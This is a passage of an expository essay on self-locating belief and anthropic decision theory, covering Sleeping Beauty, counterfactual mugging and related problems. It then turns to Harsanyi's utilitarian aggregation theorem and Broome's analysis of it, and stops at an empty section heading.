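An agent that learns from its own acts has to know which acts are its own, and copies can make this unclear. Suppose two exact copies of you wake in identical rooms, one in Paris and one in Lima. You could know the whole history of the world and still not know which city you are in. Not knowing who, where or when you are is called *self-locating uncertainty*.

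Someone who doesn't know which of several copies she is needs a rule for forming beliefs about her location. She also has to decide how much her copies' gains and losses matter to her. The first question seems to be about evidence and the second about values, but her choices depend on both answers, so we can't use her choices to test one answer without assuming the other.

### Sleeping Beauty

The standard example comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whichever way it lands. If it lands tails, they then give her a drug that makes her forget this waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

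*Halfers* answer 1/2, which was her probability on Sunday. They argue that she has learned nothing new, because she always knew she would wake at least once. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of all wakings would follow heads.

Elga argues for 1/3 without relying on repetition. When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so the two tails wakings are equally probable. Now suppose the researchers toss the coin only after the Monday waking. This shouldn't change her answer, since they don't need the result until Tuesday. If she then learned that it was Monday, nobody would have tossed the fair coin yet, so she should think heads and tails equally likely. The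 two Monday wakings are therefore equally probable too, and all three wakings have probability 1/3.

A halfer who divides her probability of tails evenly between the two days has to reject part of this argument. She gives Monday a probability of 3/4, so if she conditions on learning that it is Monday, her probability of heads becomes (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3, even if the coin has not been tossed yet.

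The thirder's position is odd in a different way. On Sunday she gives heads 1/2 but knows she will give it 1/3 on Monday, even though she won't rule out any possible world or forget anything in the meantime. Elga accepts this. When she wakes on Monday, the date becomes relevant to the coin, which it wasn't on Sunday. Heads has probability 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her new probability is a weighted average of the two. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2007) rejects both answers and proposes a hybrid, which appears to break the ordinary Bayesian rules.

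### The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

The two answers follow from general rules, which Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, states roughly as follows.

- The *self-sampling assumption*: give each world the probability an outsider would give it, then reason as if you were a random choice from the observers who actually exist in your world.
- The *self-indication assumption*: reason as if you were a random choice from all the observers who might exist, given what you know.

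Under self-sampling, heads has probability 1/2 and each of the two tails wakings has probability 1/4. Under self-indication, each of the three possible wakings starts with the probability of its world, 1/2. These add up to 3/2, so we divide each by 3/2 and get 1/3.

| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-sampling** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Self-indication** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

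DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), whose title refers to evidential decision theory, traces the difference to a single factor. If E is what you observe and *w* is a world, then

P(I observe E | w) = P(I exist | w) × (observers in w who observe E) / (all observers in w).

Self-sampling sets P(I exist | *w*) to 1 for any world that has observers. Self-indication makes it proportional to the total number of observers, so the total cancels and only the number of observers who see E remains. The dispute is therefore about whether you were more likely to exist in a world with more observers, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence either way.

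Self-sampling also needs a *reference class*, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as randomly chosen. So far it has contained only Beauty's wakings. Suppose we add eight other people, who exist whichever way the coin lands. Beauty's wakings then make up 1/9 of the class after heads and 2/10 after tails, and her probability of tails rises from 1/2 to 9/14. As the class grows, her answer approaches the thirder's 2/3. Many critics find this arbitrary, because the eight people have nothing to do with the coin.

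### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong proposes to decide what Beauty should do without first deciding what she should believe. His *anthropic decision theory* is a version of updateless decision theory for cases with copies. It uses only the outsider's probabilities, the agents' utilities and the links between the agents' decisions.

A *link* is a restriction on the combinations of acts that several agents might perform. It is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. In the twin prisoners' dilemma, twins who both believe they will act alike expect 5 from being nice and 1 from being nasty, so both are nice and their belief is true. Twins who both believe they will act differently expect 0 from being nice and 7 from being nasty, so both are nasty and their belief is false. An agent that follows Armstrong's theory accepts a self-confirming link with any other agent that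 would do the same, then maximizes expected utility given that link.

Suppose that at each waking someone offers Beauty a ticket that costs *x* and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the wakings apart, so she will buy at every waking or at none. If she buys, she loses *x* after heads and gains 1 − *x* at each of two wakings after tails. Her decision depends on how she combines the two gains.

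If she adds them, the policy of buying is worth

½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = −x/2 + (1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below 2/3. If she averages them, it is worth

−x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 − x,

so she should buy only below 1/2. At a price of 0.6, buying is worth 0.1 to someone who adds and −0.1 to someone who averages.

Adding suits a Beauty who gives all her winnings to a cause or wants the greatest total welfare for her copies, while averaging suits one who regards the Monday and Tuesday Beauties as two people and cares about their average welfare. In either case, she can do the calculation on Sunday and commit to the result. In a variant with no Sunday on which to commit, a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails. For this case, Armstrong adds the principle that agents facing the same choices, consequences and probabilities should act alike, however their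 situation came about.

The adder bets like a thirder and the averager like a halfer, though neither has used a probability that it is Monday. The problem with reference classes also reappears as a problem about values. If the averager also cares about the eight other people, the ticket costs each person an average of x/9 after heads and brings each an average of 2(1 − x)/10 after tails. The loss and gain are equal at x = 9/14, which is the probability that self-sampling gave to tails when the reference class included the same eight people.

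Armstrong applies this to a well-known objection to the self-indication assumption, Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion times as many. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because his own existence makes the larger universe a trillion trillion times more likely. Suppose there would be one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, since he wins only once if he is right. A philosopher who wants the greatest total welfare should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because all his counterparts would win the same bet. His bets are as extreme as before, but they no longer show that he claims to know the size of the universe without the physicists' test.

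### What selfish copies should pay

Selfishness is harder to define than altruism when there are copies. Armstrong imagines two otherwise identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If a coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be that one. If it lands tails, both exist. The table shows Sleeping Beauty's utilities if everyone who exists buys the ticket.

| | Probability | Selfish about one body | Selfish about one psychology |
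|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists** | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| **Heads, only Snow White exists** | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| **Tails, both exist** | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

If Sleeping Beauty cares only about one physical individual, buying the ticket at price x is worth −x/4 + (1 − x)/2 to her, so she buys it when x is below 2/3. If she instead counts whoever exists after heads as herself, because that person has exactly her mind, buying it is worth −x/2 + (1 − x)/2, so she buys it when x is below 1/2.

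It is debatable whether these calculations tell a selfish person what to do. The calculation about bodies includes a world in which Sleeping Beauty doesn't exist, and Armstrong is unsure whether we can ask anyone to reason as if they didn't know they existed. But if we remove that world, the other two have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and the ticket still breaks even at a price of 2/3.

A more serious problem is that selfish copies want different things, so an earlier self can't commit them all to a common aim. Armstrong therefore adds the principle that agents should decide alike in any two situations that have the same possible linked decisions and the same utilities for each agent. A causal decision theorist can reject this, because a selfish copy has no influence over the other copy's purchase and no interest in it. Armstrong replies that all selfish agents would benefit if everyone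 followed the principle, but a selfish agent may prefer that everyone except her follow it. Armstrong also doubts that selfishness is a stable concept. He would rather start from an agent's preferences and use them to work out which future people count as her.

### One price, two explanations

Suppose Beauty wants only to maximize her total winnings. The highest price she will pay for a ticket then depends on her probability of tails and on whether she treats her decision as evidence about what she does at the other waking. A causal decision theorist considers only the ticket in front of her, while an evidential decision theorist reasons that if she buys now and the coin landed tails, she buys twice.

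| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| **Halfer** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Thirder** | 2/3 | 4/5 |

So if she pays up to 2/3, she may be a causal thirder or an evidential halfer.

The 4/5 figure looks like a mistake, since buying above 2/3 loses money on average. The evidential thirder seems to count the extra waking twice, once when she raises her probability of tails and again when she doubles the gain. The philosopher R. A. Briggs showed that this can guarantee that she loses money. In one version of the example, Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins 17 if the coin lands heads and loses 14 if it lands tails. At each waking, she is offered another bet that loses 19 if the coin landed heads and wins 6 if it landed tails. She values it at (1/3)(−19) + (2/3)(12) = 5/3, so she accepts. She ends with 17 − 19 = −2 if the coin landed heads and −14 + 6 + 6 = −2 if it landed tails.

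DiGiovanni defends her. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the Sunday bet. If she can't, then when she wakes she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, and she has no reason to refuse a bet that looks good to her then. He adds that it would be strange to choose a rule for forming beliefs based on one's decision theory or altruism, because neither has any bearing on how the coin landed.

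Becoming a halfer doesn't fully protect an evidential decision theorist either. In an example from Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), a three-sided coin determines whether Beauty wakes only in one room, only in another, or once in each. We can call the rooms red and blue. At each waking she presses left or right. Left pays 3 if she wakes in only one room, and right pays 2 each time if she wakes in both. Always pressing left has an expected value of (2/3) × 3 = 2, and always pressing right has an expected value of (1/3) × 4 = 4/3, so on Sunday she would choose left.

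Now suppose she wakes and sees that the room is red. Halfers and thirders agree that she is as likely to wake only in this room as in both. If she presses right, she has strong evidence that she would also press right in the blue room, so right is worth ½ × 4 = 2 and left is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5. She therefore presses right, and would do the same in the blue room. This is the wrong choice by Sunday's standard, because conditioning on seeing red requires her to set aside the possibility of waking only in the blue room, where her counterpart would lose by pressing right.

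### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) raises the same problem without copies or amnesia. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor that never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. You first hear of the game when Omega tells you that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

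On the probabilities you had before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth 0. But if you condition on tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing is still worth 0.

This is also a disagreement about how to combine utilities. The person who would have seen heads is a little like Beauty at her other waking, but exists only in a world that didn't happen. Anyone who follows the policy that was best under the prior gives that person's $10,000 full weight, while anyone who conditions on the coin flip gives it none.

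The argument for conditioning is that the coin has landed, the $10,000 is not on offer, and paying achieves nothing. DiGiovanni says that someone who can bind herself before the toss should commit to paying, but someone "born into" the problem should not pay, because she never had a decision to make from the earlier point of view. In *Against dynamic consistency*, he also argues that people confuse intentions with commitments. Someone who merely intends to pay could still decide otherwise, so she may not get the benefit of a commitment.

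Defenders of paying point out that, before the toss, almost anyone would want to be the sort of person who pays. They can strengthen the case by making the game symmetrical. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays makes $9,900 every time, and someone who never pays makes nothing. A causal decision theorist who has seen the coin still refuses, because her payment doesn't affect what she would have done if it had landed the other way.

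A comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* explains that a refusal needn't be inconsistent. On the standard theory of *sophisticated choice*, a person predicts what she will later do and plans around it. If she knows she will refuse, she never makes a plan that she fails to keep. A reply notes that she would still gain if, before the toss, she could change how she makes decisions. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* adds that if agents that condition would turn themselves into agents that don't, most later agents may not condition, and it would be odd if hardly anyone used the correct way to reason. But a correct method can still be worth giving up. For example, a person might gain by making herself unable to see that a threat is real, even though her beliefs about the threat would then be less accurate.

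Some people hope to avoid the choice by appealing to self-locating uncertainty. If Omega predicts you by running an exact copy of you, you can't rule out being the copy. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you are, and you care about what the real person receives. Paying then brings her $10,000 if you are the copy and costs her $100 if you aren't, so its expected value is $4,950, even for a causal decision theorist who conditions on everything she knows. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines how far causal decision theory can justify that policy using beliefs of this kind, and requires that the beliefs not depend on the agent's utilities. The argument is less persuasive if Omega predicts you by studying your character, without running anything that could be uncertain about whether it is the copy.

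### How much depends on the prior

The most troubling objection to following the policy that is best under your prior is that your choice then depends entirely on that prior. Comments on Nesov's essay describe No-mega, a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose your prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to playing Omega's game. In expectation, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so you should pay only if *p* is below about 0.33.

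Someone who keeps to her prior has to count what No-mega would have given her even after she meets Omega, just as she counts what Omega would have given her if the coin had landed heads. If she ignores No-mega because Omega is the one standing in front of her, she is conditioning on having met Omega. She can reply that No-mega was never likely, which is true for most people, but her decision still depends on the probability she gave to No-mega before she met anyone.

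Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Soto's essay, rejects the idea that such an agent refuses to learn. He argues that she can follow a policy of responding to each new fact in the way her earlier self would have wanted, so information can't harm her. Soto agrees, but points out that the agent must decide in advance which facts her acts should depend on, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

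The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. Two players each get 2 if both yield and −10 if both stand firm. If only one stands firm, she gets 3 and the other gets 1. Each player thinks the other will yield with probability 0.95 and commits before learning more. Standing firm has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35, and yielding has one of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95, so both stand firm and get −10. Either would have done better to wait and see the other's commitment. But a player who is known to wait gives the other a reason to commit first, so waiting isn't always better.

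An agent who conditions on evidence also depends on her prior, but the evidence can correct her beliefs. If she instead follows the policy that was best under her prior, a bad prior can keep determining her actions even after she has seen that it was wrong.

### What bets cannot reveal about belief

One way to try to settle the argument between halfers and thirders is to see who wins more money. Conitzer proves that in *additive* games, where each act adds its own amount to the total and has no effect on later wakings, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximizes the expected total as calculated on Sunday, while a halfer who follows it sometimes doesn't. Suppose that at each waking, pressing left pays 3 after heads and pressing right pays 2 after tails. The halfer values left at 1.5 and right at 1, and so always presses left, which is worth 1.5 on Sunday. Always pressing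 right is worth ½ × 4 = 2, because it pays twice after tails.

Conitzer warns against reading too much into this, because false beliefs can also make money. In his game of Three Awakenings, Beauty always wakes three times. She gets $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it all three times. If she assumes that her choices at the other two wakings match each other, she always gains $100 by pressing right at the current one. A causal decision theorist therefore presses right every time and gets $100.

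Suppose Beauty plays this game if a coin with a 99 per cent chance of heads lands heads, and otherwise plays one that pays $100 for every press of left. She still presses right, which gives her an expected $99. If she mistakenly believed that the coin had a 99 per cent chance of tails, she would press left, and her expected payoff under the true probabilities would be 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 300 = $201. Her belief about the coin would still be wrong, even though it led to a higher expected payoff.

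Bets can also make a person's values look like beliefs. Armstrong imagines someone who cares about average welfare and has to choose between two tickets. One pays 1 if humanity survives a danger, and the other pays 1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. She gives each event a probability of one half. Suppose 200 billion people will ever have lived if humanity survives, and 100 billion if it doesn't. A prize raises the average twice as much in the smaller population, and only the coin ticket can pay out there, so she values it 1.5 times as much as the survival ticket. An observer might conclude that she expects humanity to die out, even though she thinks survival is as likely as heads.

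Conitzer describes a kind of test that would connect belief to action more directly. Beauty gets chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the next few minutes. In an additive game, she then has no reason to consider her other wakings, so she doesn't need to add or average payoffs across them or follow an earlier plan. If pressing right earned her two pieces after tails and pressing left earned her three after heads, she would press left if she were a halfer and right if she were a thirder. Her choice would show what she believes but not whether she is right to believe it, since each choice is the best one given her own probabilities.

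Settling that would require an argument about belief itself, such as a reason to accept or reject Elga's premise that Beauty should give an untossed coin even odds when she learns it is Monday. Whether she should then act on that belief or on her policy from Sunday is a separate question. We can't settle it by comparing winnings, because the two sides disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating her expected winnings.

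## Harsanyi's theorem with an outside and an inside account of choice

Beauty had to choose between adding and averaging because the coin determined the number of wakings. In a group with a fixed membership, adding and averaging give the same ranking. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem concerns such groups and gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a sum.

Harsanyi proved the theorem for lotteries whose probabilities everyone knows, and other economists later extended it to frameworks like Savage's. In both versions, the chooser stands outside the world and can combine any outcome with any chance or state. Broome examined the theorem in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, where people rank only events they think possible.

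### What Harsanyi proved

Suppose that everyone's preferences over a set of lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the group's preferences do too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. Let u₁, …, uₙ be utility functions for the *n* people and u₀ one for the group. In the form that Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, gives, the theorem says that there are then numbers a₁, …, aₙ and *b* such that, for every lottery L,

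u₀(L) = a₁u₁(L) + … + aₙuₙ(L) + b.

The constant *b* only moves the group's zero point. The weights a₁, …, aₙ matter more, and so far they can be negative. A group that always wanted the opposite of what everyone in it wanted would still be indifferent whenever they all were. We can exclude such groups with a stronger Pareto principle: if everyone finds A at least as good as B, and someone prefers A, the group must prefer A. We can then choose weights that are all positive.

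The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are. But the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so we can multiply each person's utility by her weight and write the group's utility as an unweighted sum of the results. Broome calls a group's preferences *utilitarian* if some choice of utility functions lets us write the group's utility this way. The name is only a label here, since these utilities represent preferences and may not measure how well off anyone is.

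### The proof with two people and three lotteries

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each assigns utility 1 to a banana and 0 to a coconut. Suppose Ann assigns 0.6 to an apple and Bob assigns 0.5 to a strawberry. We set the group's utility at 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. We then want to find the group's utility if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

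A fair coin can distribute the fruit in two ways.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Together** | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | both get coconuts |
| **Apart** | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Under either lottery, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the lotteries, so the group must be too. Because the group's preferences are coherent, its utility for each lottery is the average over heads and tails:

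½ u₀(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½ u₀(apple, coconut) + ½ u₀(coconut, strawberry).

Multiplying by 2 shows that the group's utility for giving both of them the fruit they like equals its utility for giving only one of them their fruit plus its utility for giving only the other theirs.

A third lottery connects this sum to Ann's own scale. It gives Ann a banana with probability 0.6 and a coconut otherwise, while Bob always gets a coconut. Ann finds this lottery exactly as good as an apple, and Bob is unaffected, so the group must be indifferent between the lottery and giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut. If the group's utility is 0.4 when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 when Ann gets an apple instead. Likewise, if the group's utility is 0.6 when Bob gets a banana and Ann a coconut, it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 when Bob gets a strawberry instead. The answer to the original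 question is therefore 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.54, a weighted sum of Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.5.

The argument depends mostly on the comparison between the first two lotteries. Since neither Ann nor Bob cares whether they are lucky on the same occasions, this comparison implies that the group can't care either.

### People who disagree about probabilities

Everyone in this proof agrees that the coin is fair. In Savage's framework, people supply their own probabilities, which can differ. Suppose Ann gives rain a probability of 0.7 and Bob gives it 0.5, but they agree that each of a hundred numbered balls in an urn is equally likely to be drawn.

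Ann is indifferent between getting an apple if it rains and getting an apple if the ball's number is 70 or less. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, he is indifferent too. By the Pareto principle, the group must also be indifferent, so its probability of rain is 0.7. But the same test with a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann gives the group a probability of 0.5. No coherent group can have both probabilities.

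This is an instance of what Broome calls the Probability Agreement Theorem. If each person's preferences and the group's preferences are coherent, and the group's also satisfy the Pareto principle, then every person and the group must assign the same probability to every event. The example relies on prizes that matter to only one person. If Ann and Bob had the same utilities for all outcomes, a group that used the average of their probabilities would satisfy the Pareto principle. Proofs of the theorem therefore need some assumption that people's preferences vary independently.

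The Probability Agreement Theorem shows that Harsanyi's conditions restrict the group's members as well as the group. The members must share all their beliefs, which we have no reason to expect, so the conditions are much harder to meet than they look. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) describe the aim of this kind of aggregation as making collective decisions both rational and democratic. Here "rational" means coherent and "democratic" means satisfying the Pareto principle, and a group generally can't have both when its members disagree about probabilities. Broome concludes that the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem are usually inconsistent with one another and that the theorem needs some reinterpretation before we can understand it properly.

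### Applying Pareto only to outcomes

Many economists respond by weakening the Pareto principle. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, distinguish an *ex ante* version, which applies to people's preferences before the uncertainty is resolved, from an *ex post* version, which applies to their preferences afterwards. A group can satisfy both if everyone uses the same known probabilities, but generally not if people have their own.

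On the ex post approach, the group respects unanimous preferences about outcomes but forms its own view of uncertain prospects. Suppose Ann and Bob consider a bet in which she gains 4 units of utility if it rains and loses 6 if it doesn't, while Bob loses 4 if it rains and gains 6 if it doesn't. Because they assign different probabilities to rain, each expects to gain 1. Suppose also that taking the bet lowers each person's utility by 0.5, whatever the weather. They both still want to bet, so the ex ante principle requires the group to approve. But their combined utility falls by 1 whether or not it rains, so an ex post group that adds utilities will disapprove. This doesn't violate the ex post principle, because one of them loses in each outcome.

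Such a group need not simply add utilities. It could, for instance, add them and subtract half the difference between them. It would then assign a value of 10 to an outcome in which Ann and Bob both get 5, and a value of 5 to one in which one of them gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Its preferences would still be coherent, and it would still favour any outcome that is better for one person and no worse for the other. But it would prefer 5 for each to a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing, even though Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two options.

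The argument for the ex post approach is that preferences about prospects combine what people want with what they believe. Democratic principles may require a government to respect what people want, but it's less clear that they require it to adopt people's beliefs about the weather. Broome defended the approach in 1982, but in 1990 he described a powerful objection, which is that it needs outcomes whose value doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Savage's refreshing swim is not such an outcome, because its value depends on the chance of cramp.

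For example, suppose Ann and Bob are deciding whether to go for a swim, and staying at home is worth 0 to each of them. Suppose also that the aggregator adds their utilities and averages their probabilities.

| | Probability of cramp | Utility with cramp | Utility without cramp | Utility of the swim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 0.1 | −40 | 10 | 5 |
| **Bob** | 0.5 | −10 | 2 | −4 |
| **Aggregator, cramp considered** | 0.3 | −50 | 12 | −6.6 |

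If the aggregator treats the swim as an outcome, it adds 5 and −4 to get 1, and so prefers the swim. If it treats swimming with cramp and swimming without cramp as the outcomes, it gets 0.3 × (−50) + 0.7 × 12 = −6.6, and so prefers staying at home. Neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind. *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, 2003) shows that a group's ranking may keep reversing as people describe the same situation in more and more detail.

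A single person who follows Savage's theory can usually stop at a convenient level of detail, because a finer description gives her the same preferences. An ex post group's preferences may change with a finer description, so its choice of a small world can determine its decision. Broome thinks the objection is strong but may not be conclusive, since complete possible worlds could serve as outcomes. That answer suits someone who assigns utilities to the whole physical world, but an aggregator would need to know how people rank complete worlds, which nobody has ever described. The answer is also unavailable in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, and Broome says he tests Harsanyi's theorem there because the theory has no ultimate outcomes. If the theorem holds in a theory without outcomes, nobody can avoid its conclusion by applying the Pareto principle only to outcomes.

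### What remains of the theorem inside the world

We again give utility 0 to the event that is certain to happen, and call an event *neutral* for someone if it has utility 0 for her, so that learning it has happened is neither good nor bad news for her. Broome assumes that each person's preferences and the group's are coherent in Jeffrey and Bolker's sense, and that the group's preferences satisfy the Pareto principle. He adds the weak condition that, for each person, some event matters to her but is neutral for everyone else.

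A weighted sum still follows, but it is a sum of ν, the product of utility and probability, and not of utility itself. For every event A, and with positive weights e₁, …, eₙ,

ν₀(A) = e₁ν₁(A) + … + eₙνₙ(A).

We can again include the weights in each person's units. But utility in this theory is the quotient ν/μ, so for two people the group's utility is

U₀(A) = [ν₁(A) + ν₂(A)] / μ₀(A),

while the sum of their utilities is ν₁(A)/μ₁(A) + ν₂(A)/μ₂(A). When we add fractions, we can simply add the numerators only if the denominators are the same. Here the denominators are probabilities, so the group's utility is the sum of the individual utilities if everyone's probabilities agree with the group's.

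The preferences in this theory usually fit more than one set of probabilities, and Bolker's uniqueness theorem specifies how we can rescale them. Broome proves that the group is utilitarian if such rescaling can bring the probabilities into agreement. He says, without giving the proof, that this condition is also necessary. Bradley (2003), in *Axiomatic Bayesian Utilitarianism*, shows that identical probabilities are both necessary and sufficient.

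Coherence and the Pareto principle force probabilities to agree in Savage's framework, but here they do so only for events that are neutral for everyone, such as the toss of a coin that nobody has bet on.

### Broome's first counterexample

In Broome's example, a pointer stops at random on a dial with four equal quarters. Ann's utility is −1 if it stops in the first two quarters and 1 if it stops in the last two. Bob's is 1 in the middle two and −1 in the others. Ann and Bob agree about every probability, but the group has its own probabilities. The table gives the resulting utilities.

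| Where the pointer stops | Ann's and Bob's probability | Group's probability | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Group's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quarter 1** | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Quarter 2** | 1/4 | 1/8 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Quarter 3** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Quarter 4** | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Quarter 1 or 2** | 1/2 | 3/8 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |
| **Quarter 3 or 4** | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1 | 0 | 2/5 |

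The group's preferences are coherent because its utilities are averages under its own probabilities. For instance, its utility for "quarter 1 or 2" is (1/4 × (−1) + 1/8 × 0) / (3/8) = −2/3. They also satisfy the Pareto principle, because for every event

U₀ = 2(U₁ + U₂) / (4 + U₁ − U₂),

and within the range from −1 to 1 this rises whenever Ann's utility or Bob's does.

The group's utilities in the table are not the sum of Ann's and Bob's, and no permitted rescaling can make them so. Suppose a rescaling did, changing Ann's utilities of −1 and 1 to −α and β, and Bob's to −γ and δ. Zero stays at zero under every rescaling, so quarter 2 requires α = δ and quarter 4 requires β = γ. The group's new utilities for quarters 1 and 3 are then −(α + β) and α + β. These are equal and opposite, as in the table, so only the unit of the group's scale can have changed. We can choose the units so that α +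 β = 1, which keeps the group's utilities as they are in the table. But the last two rows then require α = 2/3 and β = 2/5, which add up to 16/15 rather than 1.

It seems strange that the group can give "quarter 3 or 4" a probability of 5/8 when both its members give it 1/2. Savage's framework would rule this out. In that framework, we could offer Ann a choice between winning a prize if the pointer stops in the first two quarters and winning the same prize if it stops in the last two. She would be indifferent, and if Bob didn't care about her prize, the group would have to be indifferent too. But nothing in this example can serve as the prize, because every event within the first two quarters has utility −1 for Ann.

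The group could still be utilitarian in this case by adopting Ann's and Bob's probabilities. The example shows only that coherence and the Pareto principle don't require the group to adopt them.

### Two assumptions that restore the sum

Broome proves that the group must be utilitarian if we add two assumptions about its members:

- For every event and every person, there is another event that she finds equally good and that is neutral for everyone else.
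- Everyone's utilities are unbounded, both above and below.

Neither assumption is enough by itself. The dial satisfies the independence assumption but has bounded utilities. In Broome's other counterexample, utilities are unbounded, so probabilities can't be rescaled, and the two people disagree about them. One gives the first half of a dial a probability of 3/8, the other gives it 5/8, and the group gives it 1/2. However, their preferences are closely linked, because any event with a utility above 1 for one person also has a utility above 1 for the other. Measured from 1, the group's utility is the harmonic mean of theirs. For example, if an event has utility 4 for one person and 7 for the other, these are 3 and 6 above 1, so the group's utility is 4 above 1, which is 5. This rule satisfies the Pareto principle, but no utilitarian group is possible here, because rescaling can't make the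 two people's probabilities agree.

The proof shows why the two assumptions work together. For each event, Broome lists everyone's probability and ν, including the group's, and shows that every such list is a combination of a few basic lists. One is the list for the certain event, which has probability 1 and ν = 0 for everyone. To find the others, he takes events that are better and better, or worse and worse, for Ann but neutral for the other people, and divides each list by Ann's ν. As the events become more extreme, all the probabilities in the divided lists shrink towards zero, leaving only the entries for Ann's ν and the group's. He does the same for each other person. The list for any event therefore combines one list in which all the probabilities are equal with others in which they are all zero, so everyone must assign the event the same probability.

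Broome finds the independence assumption implausible. Almost everyone puts nuclear war near the bottom of their scale, and the assumption requires some prospect that would be just as bad for one person but leave everyone else indifferent. Perhaps a private disaster would be that bad for a purely selfish person, but the assumption is harder to satisfy the more people care about one another. The worst thing a mother can imagine may be her child's suffering, and there may be nothing equally bad for her that would leave the child indifferent.

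Versions of the theorem based on Savage's theory have also used strong independence assumptions. Peter Hammond's 1983 proof assumes that one person's utility in one state can vary over its whole range while everything else stays fixed. But the economist W. M. Gorman told Broome that the theorem Hammond relied on needs only a much weaker assumption, so the need for very strong independence may be specific to Jeffrey and Bolker's theory.

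Whether unbounded utilities are plausible is harder to judge, but Broome thinks it would at least be a large coincidence if everyone had them. He doubts that any weaker pair of assumptions would be simple and general enough to be interesting. Bradley instead derives identical probabilities from a Pareto condition and the assumption that people's rankings and the group's are separable in a particular sense.

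### Gambles that could not exist

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory allows more utility functions for the same preferences, and this extra freedom makes the theorem harder to prove. Broome had expected the opposite, because having more utility functions should give more chances of finding some that add up. Assuming unbounded utilities helps because it removes the extra freedom.

Savage's framework does not allow this freedom, because it also requires people to rank causally impossible gambles. Broome therefore suggests that groups may have to be utilitarian only because we insist that their preferences be coherent and satisfy the Pareto principle even for gambles that could not exist. He takes this as a reason to be cautious about the theorem.

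The dial supports his suspicion, since adding a prize that can't exist there would have been enough to bring the group's probabilities into line. However, the fruit lotteries need no impossible gambles. A coin can determine who gets an apple, and if everyone, including the aggregator, accepts that it is fair, then each step of that proof concerns something that could happen. A group that distributes goods, medical treatment or money therefore can't reject the argument for adding utilities just because some gambles are impossible.

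The suspicion has more force for events that nobody could assign by lottery, such as wars and climate change. People disagree most about these events, and the events affect people's probabilities and utilities in ways that a coin toss can't separate. Here, the claim that group utility must be a sum depends either on hypothetical gambles or on strong assumptions like Broome's. Hypothetical gambles may be useful as thought experiments, but an aggregator who relies on them can't claim to follow only people's actual preferences about the possibilities they face.

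### From what people prefer to what is good for them

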